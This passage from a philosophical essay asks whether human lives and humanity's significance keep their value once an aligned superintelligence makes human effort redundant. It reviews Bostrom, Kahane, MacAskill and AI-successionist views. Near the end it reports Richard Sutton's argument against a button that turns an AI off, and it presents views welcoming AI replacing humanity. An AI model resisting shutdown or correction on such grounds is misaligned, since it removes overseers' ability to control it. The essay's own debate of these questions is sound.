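But perfectionists also have reason to think little of Sisyphus's task because rolling a rock requires almost no thought. The example would be more convincing if he had to win a million games of chess against worthy opponents. Many people would then hesitate to call his life empty, though some would still wonder what the chess was for.

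Suits himself seems to have doubted whether people could live like this. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of people who can't bear the thought that they are only playing. They persuade themselves that long-solved problems need solving again, and eventually they ban the machines.

Ruth may not have to deceive herself in this way. The obstacles she faces are unnecessary, but the understanding she gains isn't trivial like putting a ball in a hole. Lederman prefers to call activities with unnecessary obstacles "artificial projects", and he includes Scott's and Amundsen's expeditions among them. But in a deeply redundant world, an AI could put the same understanding directly into Ruth's brain. Her only reason to spend six years working it out would then be that doing so is worthwhile in itself.

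### When the machine's existence is the problem

*All Play and No Work?* (2025), a paper in the Journal of Ethics, offers a more pessimistic view of work like Ruth's. Its subject is "existential unemployment", in which AI replaces people not only in jobs they do for a result but also in intrinsically valuable work such as science, philosophy and art. This is harder to put right than ordinary unemployment, because a continued income can make up for the loss of a dull job but not for the loss of a life in mathematics.

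The paper warns that AI could weaken people's incentives to do such work, leading to "a great deskilling of humanity". Ruth trained for years before she began her proof, and universities pay for such training partly because they want new theorems. If they can get theorems in four seconds, they may stop training people like her.

Perfectionists should take this worry seriously, because the possibility of excellence helps little if nobody acquires it. The scenario would at least give people free time and an endlessly patient teacher. Lederman also notes that chess has remained popular long after a computer beat Garry Kasparov. But many people start practising something difficult to earn a living and only later discover that they love it, so fewer might start if they didn't need the income.

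The paper also makes the stronger claim that the mere existence of AI systems able to do this work would undermine its meaning and value, even if people kept doing it. Sport seems to be a counterexample. Lederman points out that nobody gave up the high jump when people invented aircraft, and that the Greeks held running races long after they had tamed the horse. One of his readers, Jason Polak, replied that we watch the high jump to see a human jump, whereas with art and other intellectual work we want the finished product.

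Polak is only partly right about mathematics. An engineer wants the theorem and doesn't care who proved it, but mathematicians also want to understand why it is true. The AI makes Ruth's work less valuable to the engineer, but it doesn't reduce her understanding.

The mere existence of a more capable AI probably does not make human work less valuable either. Suppose an AI that could prove every theorem were sealed in a vault where nobody could consult it. Ruth's proof would still give the world something it lacked, and her students would still learn it from her. Her work loses value only when people can get the theorem elsewhere, so the claim would be more plausible if it were about AI that people can freely use.

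The paper concludes that the threat to meaning gives us a prima facie reason to slow AI development, one that counts unless stronger reasons outweigh it. Ruth's wish to contribute is a poor reason to make patients wait for an AI that would cure a fatal disease, but a better reason to delay one that would only deliver theorems a few years earlier.

### Understanding what others have made

Knell and Rüther agree with Danaher that automation threatens meaning, and they think it threatens striving as well as achievement. If Ruth knows that the AI will always prove a theorem before she can, she can't rationally intend to give the world a new one, just as Sisyphus can't rationally intend to leave his rock at the top once he knows that it always rolls down. She can no longer sensibly try to contribute, which Knell and Rüther call a "striving gap".

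Knell and Rüther call their answer humanistic. It avoids both of Danaher's options, retreating into games and merging people with machines. They propose that society expand teaching, nursing and other caring work, and share it out as part-time jobs. They assume that machines will lack consciousness and real empathy, and so can't fully replace people in these roles. In the rest of their time, people could study science and enjoy art that others have produced. Knell and Rüther think philosophers have wrongly dismissed this as passive, since understanding a theory or a symphony takes considerable effort. Nyholm and Rüther compare the idea to Aristotle's life of contemplation.

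A superintelligence could undermine the proposal that people find meaning in caring work, because it might nurse patients better than any human, with or without feelings. Patients would then need human nurses only if they wanted human company, though many probably would. Even so, the proposal wouldn't guarantee everyone a meaningful life. Knell and Rüther accept that people with little gift for caring and little interest in art or science would find less meaning than others.

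Their defence of understanding is stronger, and Hurka could accept it, because he values knowledge no matter who discovered it. Ruth could spend Wednesday reading the AI's proof and might find it more beautiful than her own. But if she had never written a proof herself, she would have exercised her capacity to carry out difficult aims much less than her capacity to understand.

### Losses that nothing replaces

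Ruth is fifty-five and has been a mathematician all her adult life, so games and contemplation may not satisfy her as they might satisfy people who grow up with them. Scripter argues that a displaced worker may be unable to make up her loss even if other sources of meaning exist and are better in the abstract. His claim is about the period when machines have taken some people's jobs but much of society still revolves around work.

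One of his reasons is social. As long as most adults work, a job gives people standing and a recognised way to contribute, so those who lose theirs may come to see themselves as failures. A hobby doesn't provide the same standing, however absorbing it is.

His other reason is that meaning is "thick", in that it comes from relationships people build with activities over many years. He draws on Bernard Williams's idea of a ground project, an undertaking so central to someone's life that it helps give her a reason to go on living. People can't simply choose to care as much about something else. Ruth might agree that gardening is a fine way to spend a life, but still find that it isn't right for her. Scripter accepts that people sometimes form new projects, but says this can be slow and painful, and that some people never manage it.

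Ruth's loss is therefore real even if a stranger would be just as happy gardening. But people can bear many losses that nobody can make up. A footballer who retires at thirty-five and never again cares about anything quite as much may still have a good life. Scripter's argument also gives little reason to think that later generations would suffer the same loss. He grants that the link between work and meaning depends on how a society is organised, and he sets aside a mature society in which hardly anyone has ever had a job. If Ruth's granddaughter takes up mathematics knowing that the AI is better at it, she will never have built her life around being the first to prove something.

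Whether Ruth's granddaughter would still be missing something depends on whether contribution is good in itself. Lederman thinks it is, so on his view she would have lost a good that Ruth had, even if the rest of her life made her better off overall. Scripter's account explains why this loss would hurt Ruth more than her granddaughter.

### The achievements of a species

In 1980 the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated, after a campaign involving people in many countries. It seems natural to call this one of humanity's achievements, although humanity isn't a person and most of its members did nothing to help. A group meets Bradford's conditions if its members coordinate their efforts and together understand enough about how those efforts lead to the result. The vaccination campaign easily meets these conditions. Mathematics meets them more loosely, since its contributors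 never agreed on a plan, but each generation has deliberately built on what earlier ones proved.

A joint achievement lets its participants feel part of something larger than their own work, which a private one doesn't. Lederman feels part of humanity's large projects, although he works in what he calls a "little backwater of human thought", because he understands enough of what the leading figures are doing. He fears that a superintelligence's projects would be as incomprehensible to him as ours are to a cockroach. Ruth might then be unable to follow the AI's latest mathematics, and so couldn't think of her own work as even a small part of it.

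Human mathematicians could still carry on their own tradition, proving theorems at their own pace and explaining them to one another. This tradition would be a collective form of excellence, and Ruth's proof would have a place in it. Her proof would add to what people have worked out for themselves, even though the result would already be known. Something similar could be true of music, architecture and sport. But people could not repeat an achievement like the eradication of smallpox, because in the scenario the AI would deal with the next disease before a human campaign could begin.

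Perfectionism doesn't obviously require collective achievements to be large, because effort and competence don't depend on scale. Redirecting a galaxy by pressing a button would hardly count as an achievement. Playing in a string quartet for half an hour may exercise more human capacities than signing an order that affects a continent.

However, scale does matter to some extent in Hurka's theory, because he gives more weight to aims that extend over more people and longer times. By that standard, governing a civilisation across many planets for thousands of years could be among the greatest exercises of practical reason open to humanity, if people did the planning themselves. A perfectionist who accepts this has a reason to regret the scenario, even without wanting to be important. People could still govern their towns and run their orchestras, but no group of them could ever attempt the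 largest and most complicated task of this kind. How bad that is depends on how much weight scale deserves compared with the difficulty and depth that Ruth found in a single theorem.

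## The view that significance is one good among several

Suppose a fishing family leaves an island of ninety people for a large city abroad. On the island, every adult had a vote at the monthly meeting, which settled everything from the ferry timetable to the size of the catch. In the city, the family earns four times as much and the children have better schools and doctors, but as foreigners they can't vote. They have lost something, but most people would still say they were right to go.

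Pluralists about the value of whole futures count humanity's significance as one real good among several. Losing it makes the future worse in that respect, and other goods may or may not make up for the loss. Pluralists disagree both with people who think humanity matters only while it steers and with people who think a world of happy lives lacks nothing. But their position stays vague until they say what the other goods are, whom significance is good for, and how the goods combine.

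### Bostrom's five lines of defence

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* tries at length to list the goods that would survive deep redundancy, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. In *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about the book, he compares the chores of ordinary life to an insect's exoskeleton. People have always had to do things like earn the rent and brush their teeth, and these chores give a life its shape as the shell holds the insect's soft parts in place. He asks whether people without such chores would become "contented pleasure blobs".

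His answer, as quoted in The Independent, is "five rings of defence" against futility: pleasure, the texture of experience, activity done for its own sake, artificial purpose, and social and cultural ties.

Bostrom thinks people are too quick to sneer at pleasure. They imagine a drug addict on a dirty mattress, but he suspects they would change their minds if they could try the pleasures that mature technology could provide. He finds pleasure intellectually uninteresting but says it may be the most important item on the list.

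"Texture" is his term for what else is in a person's mind while she feels pleasure. She could be enjoying a painting, a proof or somebody's kindness. He points out that some traditional pictures of heaven consist of this kind of pleasure, since the blessed feel joy from contemplating a perfectly good God.

Even if people had nothing they needed to do, they could still dance or swim for the sake of it. Where an activity needs a goal, they could make one up, as golfers do. As in Suits's account of games, overcoming the obstacles themselves would be part of the goal, so an AI couldn't reach it for them.

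Social and cultural ties bear most directly on significance, because they give people purposes they haven't invented for themselves. Bostrom imagines a person who wants someone else's wishes to come true. If that someone wishes her to do something herself, no machine can do it for her. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding speech. An AI might write a better one, but the couple wanted their friend to think of something to say. Bostrom admits that the two-person case is "a little bit hokey" but thinks subtler versions are common. For instance, people who care about a tradition would not think it was continuing if robots performed the rituals.

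Bostrom also expects people to notice what he calls quiet values, such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He thinks war, illness and the rent have hidden these values, as the sun hides the stars by day. Once those urgent problems are gone, it would make sense to care more about quiet values. A sceptic could reply that people also start caring about small things when they have lost large ones. A retired surgeon who becomes passionate about her roses may have discovered how good roses are, or she may be settling for them because she can no longer operate. If Bostrom is right, she should be able to look back and see that she had reason to care about roses all along.

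None of the five gives people back any influence over the wider future. Bostrom doesn't claim that everything of value would survive, and he says people might have to give up or thoroughly rethink some of their values.

### Whether life would stay interesting

Bostrom distinguishes having an interesting life from feeling interested. Chace reports that, in Bostrom's view, people able to edit their own minds could abolish boredom but not boringness. The example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired his brain to delight in carving perfect chair legs. After carving hundreds of thousands of them, he isn't bored, but his life is profoundly boring. A hedonist would see nothing wrong with Peer's life, so the example persuades only people who already think that an interesting life is good apart from how it feels.

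People who live very long lives might run out of interesting things to experience. The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, says Bostrom isn't sure whether even the supply of possible art is endless. Bostrom suggests that whenever people ran out, they could adjust their standards a little and so notice ever finer differences. This sounds uncomfortably like what Peer did. Bostrom's case is stronger for pleasures that don't depend on novelty. The 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier.

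How interesting a life is also depends on the scale at which we view it. If we judge by how much each experience adds to what a person already knows, most lives are most interesting in infancy. Bostrom concedes that his lectures can't compete with the toy xylophone his listeners got when they turned one, but nobody concludes from this that adult life is worthless. Bostrom imagines that a civilisation that had stopped developing might be like "a living kaleidoscope", in which fixed rules keep producing new patterns. Its history might look monotonous over a million years, although any given week could be full of surprises.

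### Purpose and meaning on a larger scale

Alexander arranges Bostrom's proposals by how strict a person is about what counts as cheating. Someone who objects only to stimulating the brain directly can spend her time on art. If she also wants drama and a chance of failure, she can climb Everest without help. If she wants to make a difference to somebody, a friend could pledge to be sad unless she reaches the top. Alexander finds the pledge gimmicky, though he thinks playing for a team that her town cares about would be a more natural version.

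Some people will want to make a difference that nobody has set up for their benefit. Alexander says the best Bostrom can offer them is religious ritual or something like it. A person can't send a robot to fast for her on Yom Kippur, and an atheist might be the only one able to carry out her grandmother's last wish. Beyond such cases, Alexander doubts that anyone could make a unique contribution, or one that affects many living people. He adds that most people don't make such contributions now.

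Bostrom's account therefore preserves purpose on the scale of a family or congregation, but not of a civilisation. It is a good answer to someone who fears having no reason to get up in the morning, but it offers little to someone who wants people to decide how the galaxy develops.

Bostrom also considers meaning. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life requires a person to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that lives in a deeply redundant world would fail this test. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate the good around them, and would have better opportunities to do so than we have. He builds this into his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", which doesn't require people to bring about good.

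Bostrom may have conceded too much to Metz. A friend who writes a wedding speech produces value that no machine could have produced, so her life has some meaning even on a strict reading of Metz's condition. Bostrom needs his own theory for people who can appreciate value but no longer produce it. Suppose a woman who can't leave her bed follows every advance against malaria with delight. Many people would call her life meaningful. Wolf would probably disagree, because she thinks meaning comes from being able to do something about what one loves.

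### Doubts about the picture

Alexander also doubts that Bostrom's remaining sources of purpose would last. If scientists fully understood genetics and training, a computer could tell a weightlifter exactly how much she would lift in two years. If people had robot bodies, the richest competitor would buy the best one and win. People with vastly greater intelligence might also work out which religion was true, and going to church would then be like filing a tax return. If they found that none was true, they would lose the rituals as well.

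The argument about sport applies mainly to suspense in top-level competition. A woman who knows she will finish a marathon in just over four hours still has to run it, and parents enjoy racing their children even when they know who will win.

Alexander's biggest complaint is that Bostrom wrote several pieces of fiction for the book and set none of them in utopia. He thinks that if utopian lives were recognisably happy and meaningful, somebody ought to be able to tell a story about them, and he isn't sure he could. This is weak evidence against such lives, since stories need trouble in a way that lives don't. He is more enthusiastic about Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones without rescue machines, where climbers who fall really die. People would then have to decide whether a climber who changes her mind in a crevasse should have a way to call for help. Alexander takes this as a sign that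 politics might be a source of meaning even in utopia. An aligned superintelligence could leave such questions to people, although the answers would affect little outside the zones.

Robin Hanson objects in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (Overcoming Bias) that Bostrom's list of goods belongs to a particular time and class. Bostrom says little about honour or about having as many descendants as there are stars, which people in other societies have wanted very much. Hanson expects future people's values to differ from Bostrom's at least as much as theirs do. This is a problem for any pluralist, including one who lists steering the future as a good, because a list of goods may record only what people in its author's circle enjoy.

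### When importance is good for someone

Bostrom asks what would remain if humanity lost its significance. Kahane's *Importance, Fame, And Death* is more useful for understanding that loss, because it argues that importance can be good in itself for the person who has it.

Kahane begins with cases in which people want importance but can expect no reward for it. Stendhal, who died in 1842 with none of his books in print, had compared his ambitions to a lottery ticket whose grand prize was to be read in 1935. Kahane also imagines a Cold War mole whom nobody knows anything about, not even her handlers. She wants the right side to win, but she may also want to be one of the people who made it win.

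Wanting to be important doesn't make importance worth having, and Kahane adds two conditions. First, the difference a person makes has to be good. A lazy laboratory technician who starts an epidemic that kills everyone may be one of the most important people who ever lived, but there is nothing in this for him. Second, the difference has to come from what Kahane calls the person's directed agency. Someone whose rare genetic mutation allows doctors to eradicate a disease has made an enormous positive difference without doing anything. Kahane suspects that some people would still see something in it for her, but unlike the mole's, her importance doesn't come from directed agency.

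This good is separate from meaning. Bill Clinton's life may be more meaningful in some respects than it was when he was president, but he is much less important, and Kahane thinks we would easily understand if Clinton felt a deep loss. Kahane thinks there was something in posthumous glory for Stendhal, but doesn't find it useful to count that glory as an addition to his well-being. If goods of this kind exist, they explain how the violin repairer's brother can have a life as high in welfare as any and still regret that people no longer run the galaxy. He regrets losing a good that was partly his but was never part of his welfare. Welfarists could instead include importance on an objective list of welfare goods, but they would then have to admit that his life goes worse in one way.

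### Importance that benefits nobody

Kahane's two conditions fit awkwardly with his view that importance needs no causal reach. On that view, humanity could be as important as anything can be in the scenario if nothing else in the universe had value. But much of this importance would come from the absence of anything else of value, while the machine would be mostly responsible for keeping human lives good. Humanity would be in roughly the same position as the woman with the mutation, since it could have the greatest possible importance without that importance being good for anyone.

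Kahane's two claims are consistent because one is about what importance is and the other is about when it is worth having. He imagines a spiritual leader who appears in humanity's last decade and guides people to enlightenment before they peacefully die out. Her influence lasts only a few years, but she is among the most important figures in human history, and she earned that importance. Agency therefore makes importance worth having, even when the agent's influence doesn't last long.

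Significance does require that people have something to do, however. In the scenario, a superintelligence could presumably have led people to enlightenment earlier and more gently, so the leader would have nothing to do, even if her work required only limited influence. People would be better placed to contribute goods that have to come from them. Raising children well would still make the universe better, but each parent directs her efforts at her own child, and nobody directs the total. People might come to think of living well as something they were doing together on behalf of an otherwise empty universe, and their importance would then partly reflect their agency.

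Kahane thinks importance is valuable because it answers a fear that our actions, or even our existence, make hardly any difference to the world. In this version of the scenario, the fear about our actions would be largely justified, but the fear about our existence would be groundless, because without people there would be nothing of value anywhere.

### Adding goods and multiplying them

Even if all this is right, it leaves open how bad the loss is. Hammerton makes a similar complaint about *Deep Utopia*. Bostrom suggests that rich experiences could compensate for a lack of meaning, but he doesn't explain how to weigh one source of value against another, so we can't tell whether the exchange is worth it.

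Such an account would have to settle how the goods combine. In an invented example, each future gets a score out of 10 for welfare and another for shared agency, meaning people's joint part in deciding where their civilisation goes. The scenario scores 10 for welfare and 0 for shared agency. If the goods add, with a weight of 0.9 for welfare and 0.1 for shared agency, its overall score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 out of 10. If the goods multiply, its overall score is 10 × 0 = 0.

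By comparison, a future in which people keep control and make plenty of mistakes might score 6 for welfare and 8 for shared agency. Adding gives it 6.2, well behind the scenario. Multiplying gives it 48 out of 100, or 4.8 out of 10, which puts it far ahead. So two pluralists could agree on every score and still disagree about whether to hand over control.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the best-known recent case for multiplying. In *Better Futures* (2025), he argues that people who care about the long term should work on making good futures better as well as on survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and its future if it survives would be only 10% as good as the best it could feasibly achieve. Removing every threat to survival would gain 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%). Perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would gain 72% (80%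 × 90%).

The 10% figure is low partly because a single flaw may ruin an otherwise very good future. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They think it could still lose most of its potential value if, for example, its inhabitants treated digital minds as property. They suggest treating the value of the future as a product of several factors, so that doing badly on one can greatly reduce the total. In their example, a future of happy and free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity.

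They illustrate this with six factors scored between 0 and 1, five of them from 0.87 to 0.99 and the other 0.03. The average is 0.78, but the product is only about 0.02. They also consider a case with five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.5 and the average product is about 0.03. Even a future better than three quarters of the others has a product of only about 0.034.

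Shared agency isn't one of their factors. MacAskill sets aside whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process. He lists permanent disempowerment alongside extinction as a near-term catastrophe, but he and Moorhouse say that society might reach a near-best future if it were run by AI systems that had the right moral views and acted on them. Anyone using their model against the scenario has to argue separately that humanity's lack of control would act as a multiplier that lowers the value of the whole future.

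### What would favour each rule

Multiplying the values of two goods makes sense when one is worth little without the other. A friendship with perfect warmth and no sincerity is worth less than half of a good friendship, because warmth is worth having only if the friend means it. So whether to multiply welfare by shared agency depends on whether welfare is worth little without shared agency, as warmth is without sincerity.

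The fishing family suggests that it isn't. Their dinners in the city taste as good as they would if the parents could vote, and their daughter's recovery from pneumonia is as great a relief. Medieval serfs had no say in where their civilisation went, and it was still much better for them to be happy than miserable. On the multiplying rule, none of this would count. Once shared agency is 0, raising everyone's welfare from 2 to 10 leaves the score at 0, and an AI that ended all disease would have added nothing.

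The difficulty is plainer on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, which sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. To value any other future, they find the gamble between those two that would be equally good, and the future's value is the gamble's chance of the best outcome. If the scenario is worth 0, we should prefer a one-in-a-million chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of long, free and happy lives. Few people dislike the Culture enough to choose that gamble. If we instead add the goods using the weights above, we should prefer a gamble only if its chance of the best future is greater than 90%.

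Moorhouse and MacAskill also point to people for whom everything goes well except for chronic pain or severe depression. Their well-being may be closer to that of an average person than to the best lives. This is true, but pain and depression do much of their damage by spoiling other things. It is hard to enjoy a concert, or be patient with a child, while your back hurts. Losing control of the galaxy could do similar damage if it demoralised people, but the scenario's score of 10 for welfare in the example already accounts for any such effect, so counting it separately would count it twice.

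A better argument against simple addition is that shared agency might enhance other goods without being a condition of them. An engineer's work may be worth more if it belongs to a project that her own species directs, and a civilisation's art may gain value if its makers help shape their own history. If the complete lack of shared agency reduced the value of everything else by a fifth, the scenario would score 8. Its inhabitants might be unaware of the reduction, since Moorhouse and MacAskill rightly warn that a future can lose much of its potential value without making anyone discontented.

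Adding doesn't guarantee that the scenario scores higher either, because the weight of 0.1 was arbitrary. With equal weights, the scenario scores 5 and the future under human control scores 7. For these two futures, the scenario scores higher only if shared agency has less than a third of the total weight.

Whether shared agency deserves a third of the weight depends partly on whom it is good for. If it is good only for the individuals who share in it, each person's share is probably small. Suppose it is worth one pleasant afternoon a year to each of them. A superintelligence that rid the world of colds would make up for that loss for most people. Anyone who gives shared agency a third of the weight must therefore think either that it is worth far more than this to ordinary people, or that it makes a future better in a way that isn't good for anyone in particular. Both rules also rely on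 the scenario scoring 0 for shared agency, which would be wrong if some of what an aligned superintelligence does on people's behalf counts as their own doing.

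## Whether an aligned AI's influence on the future counts as humanity's

Suppose an aligned superintelligence builds ten thousand cities around a distant star. No human chose the star, drew the plans, or could understand the reasons for building there. But humans built the AI, its values came from theirs, and it acts on their behalf. If any of these facts makes the cities partly humanity's doing, people in the scenario still have some shared agency, and a score of 0 for it is too low.

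Any of these facts could hold without the others. People could build an AI whose values did not come from theirs, and a machine built by aliens could agree to act for humanity. Each fact resembles a familiar relation in which one person gets credit for what others do. A founder gets some credit for what her institution does, a parent for what her child does, and a client for what her representative does in her name.

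### Founding an institution

In 1860 Florence Nightingale opened a training school for nurses in London. Its graduates went on to run hospitals elsewhere, and it seems fair to give her some credit for their care of patients she never met. She understood nursing, had a clear purpose for the school, and could complain when it fell short.

If a woman endows a village school and two centuries later it has become a physics laboratory, she deserves some credit for the laboratory's existence. But she couldn't have understood its results and had no say in its work, so nobody would call the discoveries hers. The builders of a superintelligence could be in her position within a few years.

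Even their credit for the AI's existence shrinks if a rival would soon have built one anyway. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) offer a way to measure this in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. They consider some feature of the world, such as a headache or the use of QWERTY keyboards, and ask how much of its value depends on a particular event. V is the total value the feature contributes if the event happens, and T is how long the feature then lasts. ΔV and ΔT are the differences the event makes to each.

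- Significance is ΔV/ΔT, the extra value divided by the extra time.
- Persistence is T.
- Contingency is ΔT/T, the share of the feature's duration that depends on the event.

"Significance" here means only value per unit of time, which is much narrower than importance. Multiplying persistence, contingency and significance gives ΔV. In the note's example, a feature contributes 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. It would be present in the middle two periods without the event, which adds the first and the last. Persistence is 4, contingency is 1/2, and significance is 4.5, the average of 1 and 8. Their product is 9, the total value of the two added periods.

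Suppose a team builds an aligned superintelligence that governs well for a million years, until a natural disaster ends everything. In each of those years it does one unit more good than people would have done by themselves. The team's contribution depends on what would have happened without them.

| Without the team | Significance | Persistence | Contingency | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
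| Nobody ever builds an aligned AI | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| A rival builds an equally good one ten years later | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10 |
| The rival has a 90% chance of doing so, and otherwise nobody ever does | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.100009 | 100,009 |

If the rival was certain to succeed, the team is responsible for ten good years out of a million. Their credit falls by a factor of 100,000, although they did the same work. They would get no credit if the AI were going to last a million years from whenever somebody switched it on, because a delay would only make those years start later.

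The founders are still responsible for only a tiny share of the value if the AI's contribution grows over time. Suppose its yearly contribution starts at one unit and rises by one unit each year, so that a ten-year delay makes every later year worth ten units less. The founders are then responsible for about ten million units out of five hundred billion, or one part in 50,000. MacAskill and colleagues suggest an alternative definition of contingency, ΔV/V, which gives this figure. Their main definition still gives one part in 100,000, because it measures years rather than value.

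In the last row of the table, a one-in-ten chance that nobody else would have succeeded raises the founders' expected contribution from 10 units to 100,009. Nearly all of that contribution comes from that chance, so if the founders deserve a great deal of credit, it is mainly for making a good outcome more likely, and hardly at all for getting there first.

These figures measure how much difference the founders made, which isn't the same as what they did. A paramedic who restarts a man's heart has saved his life, even if her colleague would have done it ten seconds later. In the same way, the team did build the AI. But building it is one act, finished before the first city goes up. For the cities to be humanity's doing as well, something of humanity has to shape the AI's later decisions.

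### Bringing up a child

An obvious reason to count an aligned AI's influence as humanity's is that its values came from us. A woman who raised her son to be honest may feel some pride when he becomes a judge and refuses a bribe. In Scientific American's *Microbes, Natural Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence*, the astronomer Avi Loeb similarly imagines that people could pass on the "flame of consciousness" to AI avatars, which would promote our goals in the universe "as if they were our children".

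The way developers build AI today gives the comparison some basis. Arena's *The Silicon Man*, an essay about humanity's purpose in an age of superintelligence, points out that developers train models on an enormous stock of human writing, from great literature to Reddit threads. If superintelligence comes from the same methods, it won't be wholly alien to us. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) go further in *Human Extinction and AI*, suggesting that even a superintelligence that had replaced every human would be a "super-successor" incorporating much of what humans had been and done.

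Learning from human writing is a weak kind of inheritance, though, because that writing includes the speeches of tyrants, and an AI could learn a great deal from them without carrying on anything we would want continued. An aligned AI has learned the right things, but people may find its conduct harder to judge than a parent finds a child's. The judge's mother can see that refusing a bribe is honest, and if he did something that puzzled her, he could explain it and she could tell him he was wrong. A superintelligence might apply what it learned about kindness to minds no human can imagine, in ways no human would recognise as kind. People could say that their values had started the process, but they couldn't tell whether those values were still guiding it.

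A more basic objection is that a parent's importance is distinct from the child's. László Polgár set out to show that parents could raise chess prodigies, and he taught his three daughters from early childhood. Few parents have shaped their children so deliberately. One of the daughters, Judit, beat Garry Kasparov in a game in 2002. Polgár is important in the history of chess teaching because of what his daughters achieved, but he didn't beat Kasparov himself. If the victory is Judit's own despite his contribution, the cities around the star are also the AI's own, however carefully people instilled its values.

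Someone might answer that Judit Polgár is a separate person with a life of her own, whereas an AI could be more like an instrument. That would support counting the AI's influence as humanity's, but it gives up the comparison with a child. A violinist's music is hers because the violin has no say in what it plays. In this scenario the AI makes all the large decisions, so it isn't an instrument in that sense.

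### Building a successor as humanity's significant act

People who want humanity to create its own successors can accept all this. In the strongest version of their view, the AI's later actions don't have to count as ours, because creating a mind greater than our own is already the most significant thing we could do. Scientific American introduced Loeb's article with the suggestion that building our successors might be humanity's greatest achievement.

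Daniel Faggella, a podcaster who runs an AI research firm, calls such a mind a "worthy successor". He defines it as an entity that surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value" (quoted in Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*). His essay on the idea, "A Worthy Successor - The Purpose of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), is listed on the page *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"* for his podcast, The Trajectory. Faggella expects humanity to fade out soon after AGI arrives and hopes for "a nice way of bowing out". But in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), which calls supporters of such views "AI successionists", the former congressman Brad Carson says he wants AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing".

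One can hold the view without wanting humanity to disappear. Gioachino Rossini finished his last opera at thirty-seven and lived almost forty more years, and his retirement did not diminish *The Barber of Seville*. Humanity's position under an aligned superintelligence could be similar, since people would have done something very important and could then enjoy themselves.

Arena's essay tries to explain what would make creating superintelligence the point of human existence. It starts from Elon Musk's remark that humanity may be a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main program. The essay adds that minds far greater than ours could better find whatever meaning the universe contains, so humanity's task might be to create them rather than to find that meaning ourselves.

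The essay discusses an objection from Nozick. If we learned that aliens had bred humans for food, that would explain why we exist and what we are for, but hardly anyone would accept it as the meaning of life. The essay replies that people want a purpose that is cosmic in scale, relevant to their own lives, and good. Being food fails this test, but creating superintelligence might pass it. Whether it is good depends on what the successor is like. Creating an unconscious machine that filled the galaxy with factories would be a poor reason for humanity to have existed. The cosmologist Martin Rees regards humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence, but the title of his interview with The Trajectory, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, makes consciousness a condition.

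Charlie Taben makes a bolder claim in *Creation as Cosmic Revelation*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, where he edits a series on technology. He argues that people are by nature creators and that creating AI expresses this nature more fully than anything else, so it affirms human significance instead of displacing it. He relies on the idea that the universe has a purpose, which many philosophers reject, but someone could consider creating a new kind of mind a magnificent achievement without accepting that idea. Taben also insists that creators remain distinct from what they create and that AI may come to exceed its makers. This would make AI a more impressive creation, but it would also be harder to count what AI does as humanity's own doing.

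The successor view is right that building an aligned superintelligence would be a great achievement that nothing later could undo. But the achievement would belong to the founding generation, not to everyone born afterwards, and humans might do less of the building than the view suggests. Arena describes the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which each AI designs a slightly smarter one. If that happened, people would have built only the first AI in a long series, and would be more like distant ancestors than parents of the mind that designs the cities.

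Starting from Kahane's account of cosmic significance, Lavazza and Vilaça argue that if humans face extinction, they should transfer their value and significance to artificial "heirs" that are at least conscious or rational. They hope this would keep humanity's importance from being lost. People can pass on knowledge, skills and stories. But if the heirs are conscious, the value of their lives and the importance that comes with it belong to them, just as the value of a child's life never belonged to her mother. In the scenario considered here, where humans survive, having such heirs would even reduce humanity's share of the total value.

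The Trajectory reports that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pictures humanity's successor as a civilisation that grows wiser, with AI helping people to think more clearly, rather than as a single entity that takes over from them. People would then be part of what succeeds them and wouldn't depend on it for their significance. This differs from the scenario considered here, in which the AI makes the decisions.

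### Appointing a representative

One person's act can count as another's. If a woman authorises a solicitor to sell her house, she has sold it when he signs the contract, even if she is asleep at the time. She chose him, told him what she wanted, and could dismiss him if he went beyond her instructions.

The AI's role as our representative is the most promising ground for calling its work ours, because it concerns what the AI does now rather than where it came from. But it conflicts with the comparison to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the Turing Award winner Richard Sutton, who compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button that turned a child off for doing the wrong thing. Few would, but a client who can't dismiss her solicitor has lost much of the basis for counting his acts as hers. The more an AI resembles a grown child with a life of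 its own, the less entitled people are to correct it at will, as they could a representative.

People can hold a representative to account without understanding everything it does. Someone who can't read a balance sheet can still sack her accountant when her savings disappear. People could also judge an AI by its effects on their health or freedom. They would find it much harder to judge a plan for another galaxy whose results won't appear for a million years, and a right to object to such a plan would be of little use if they couldn't tell when to use it.

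Suppose the woman develops severe dementia, and the solicitor, who still has legal authority, sells her house and invests the money honestly and well, but in ways she could never follow. In law he acts on her behalf, but nobody would say that she is managing her investments. He has become more like a guardian, whose actions are for her benefit but are not hers. An aligned superintelligence that acts only for people's good is a guardian in this sense. To be more than that, it has to act on their wishes, and people have no wishes about most of what it could do.

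### Acting on what people would have wanted

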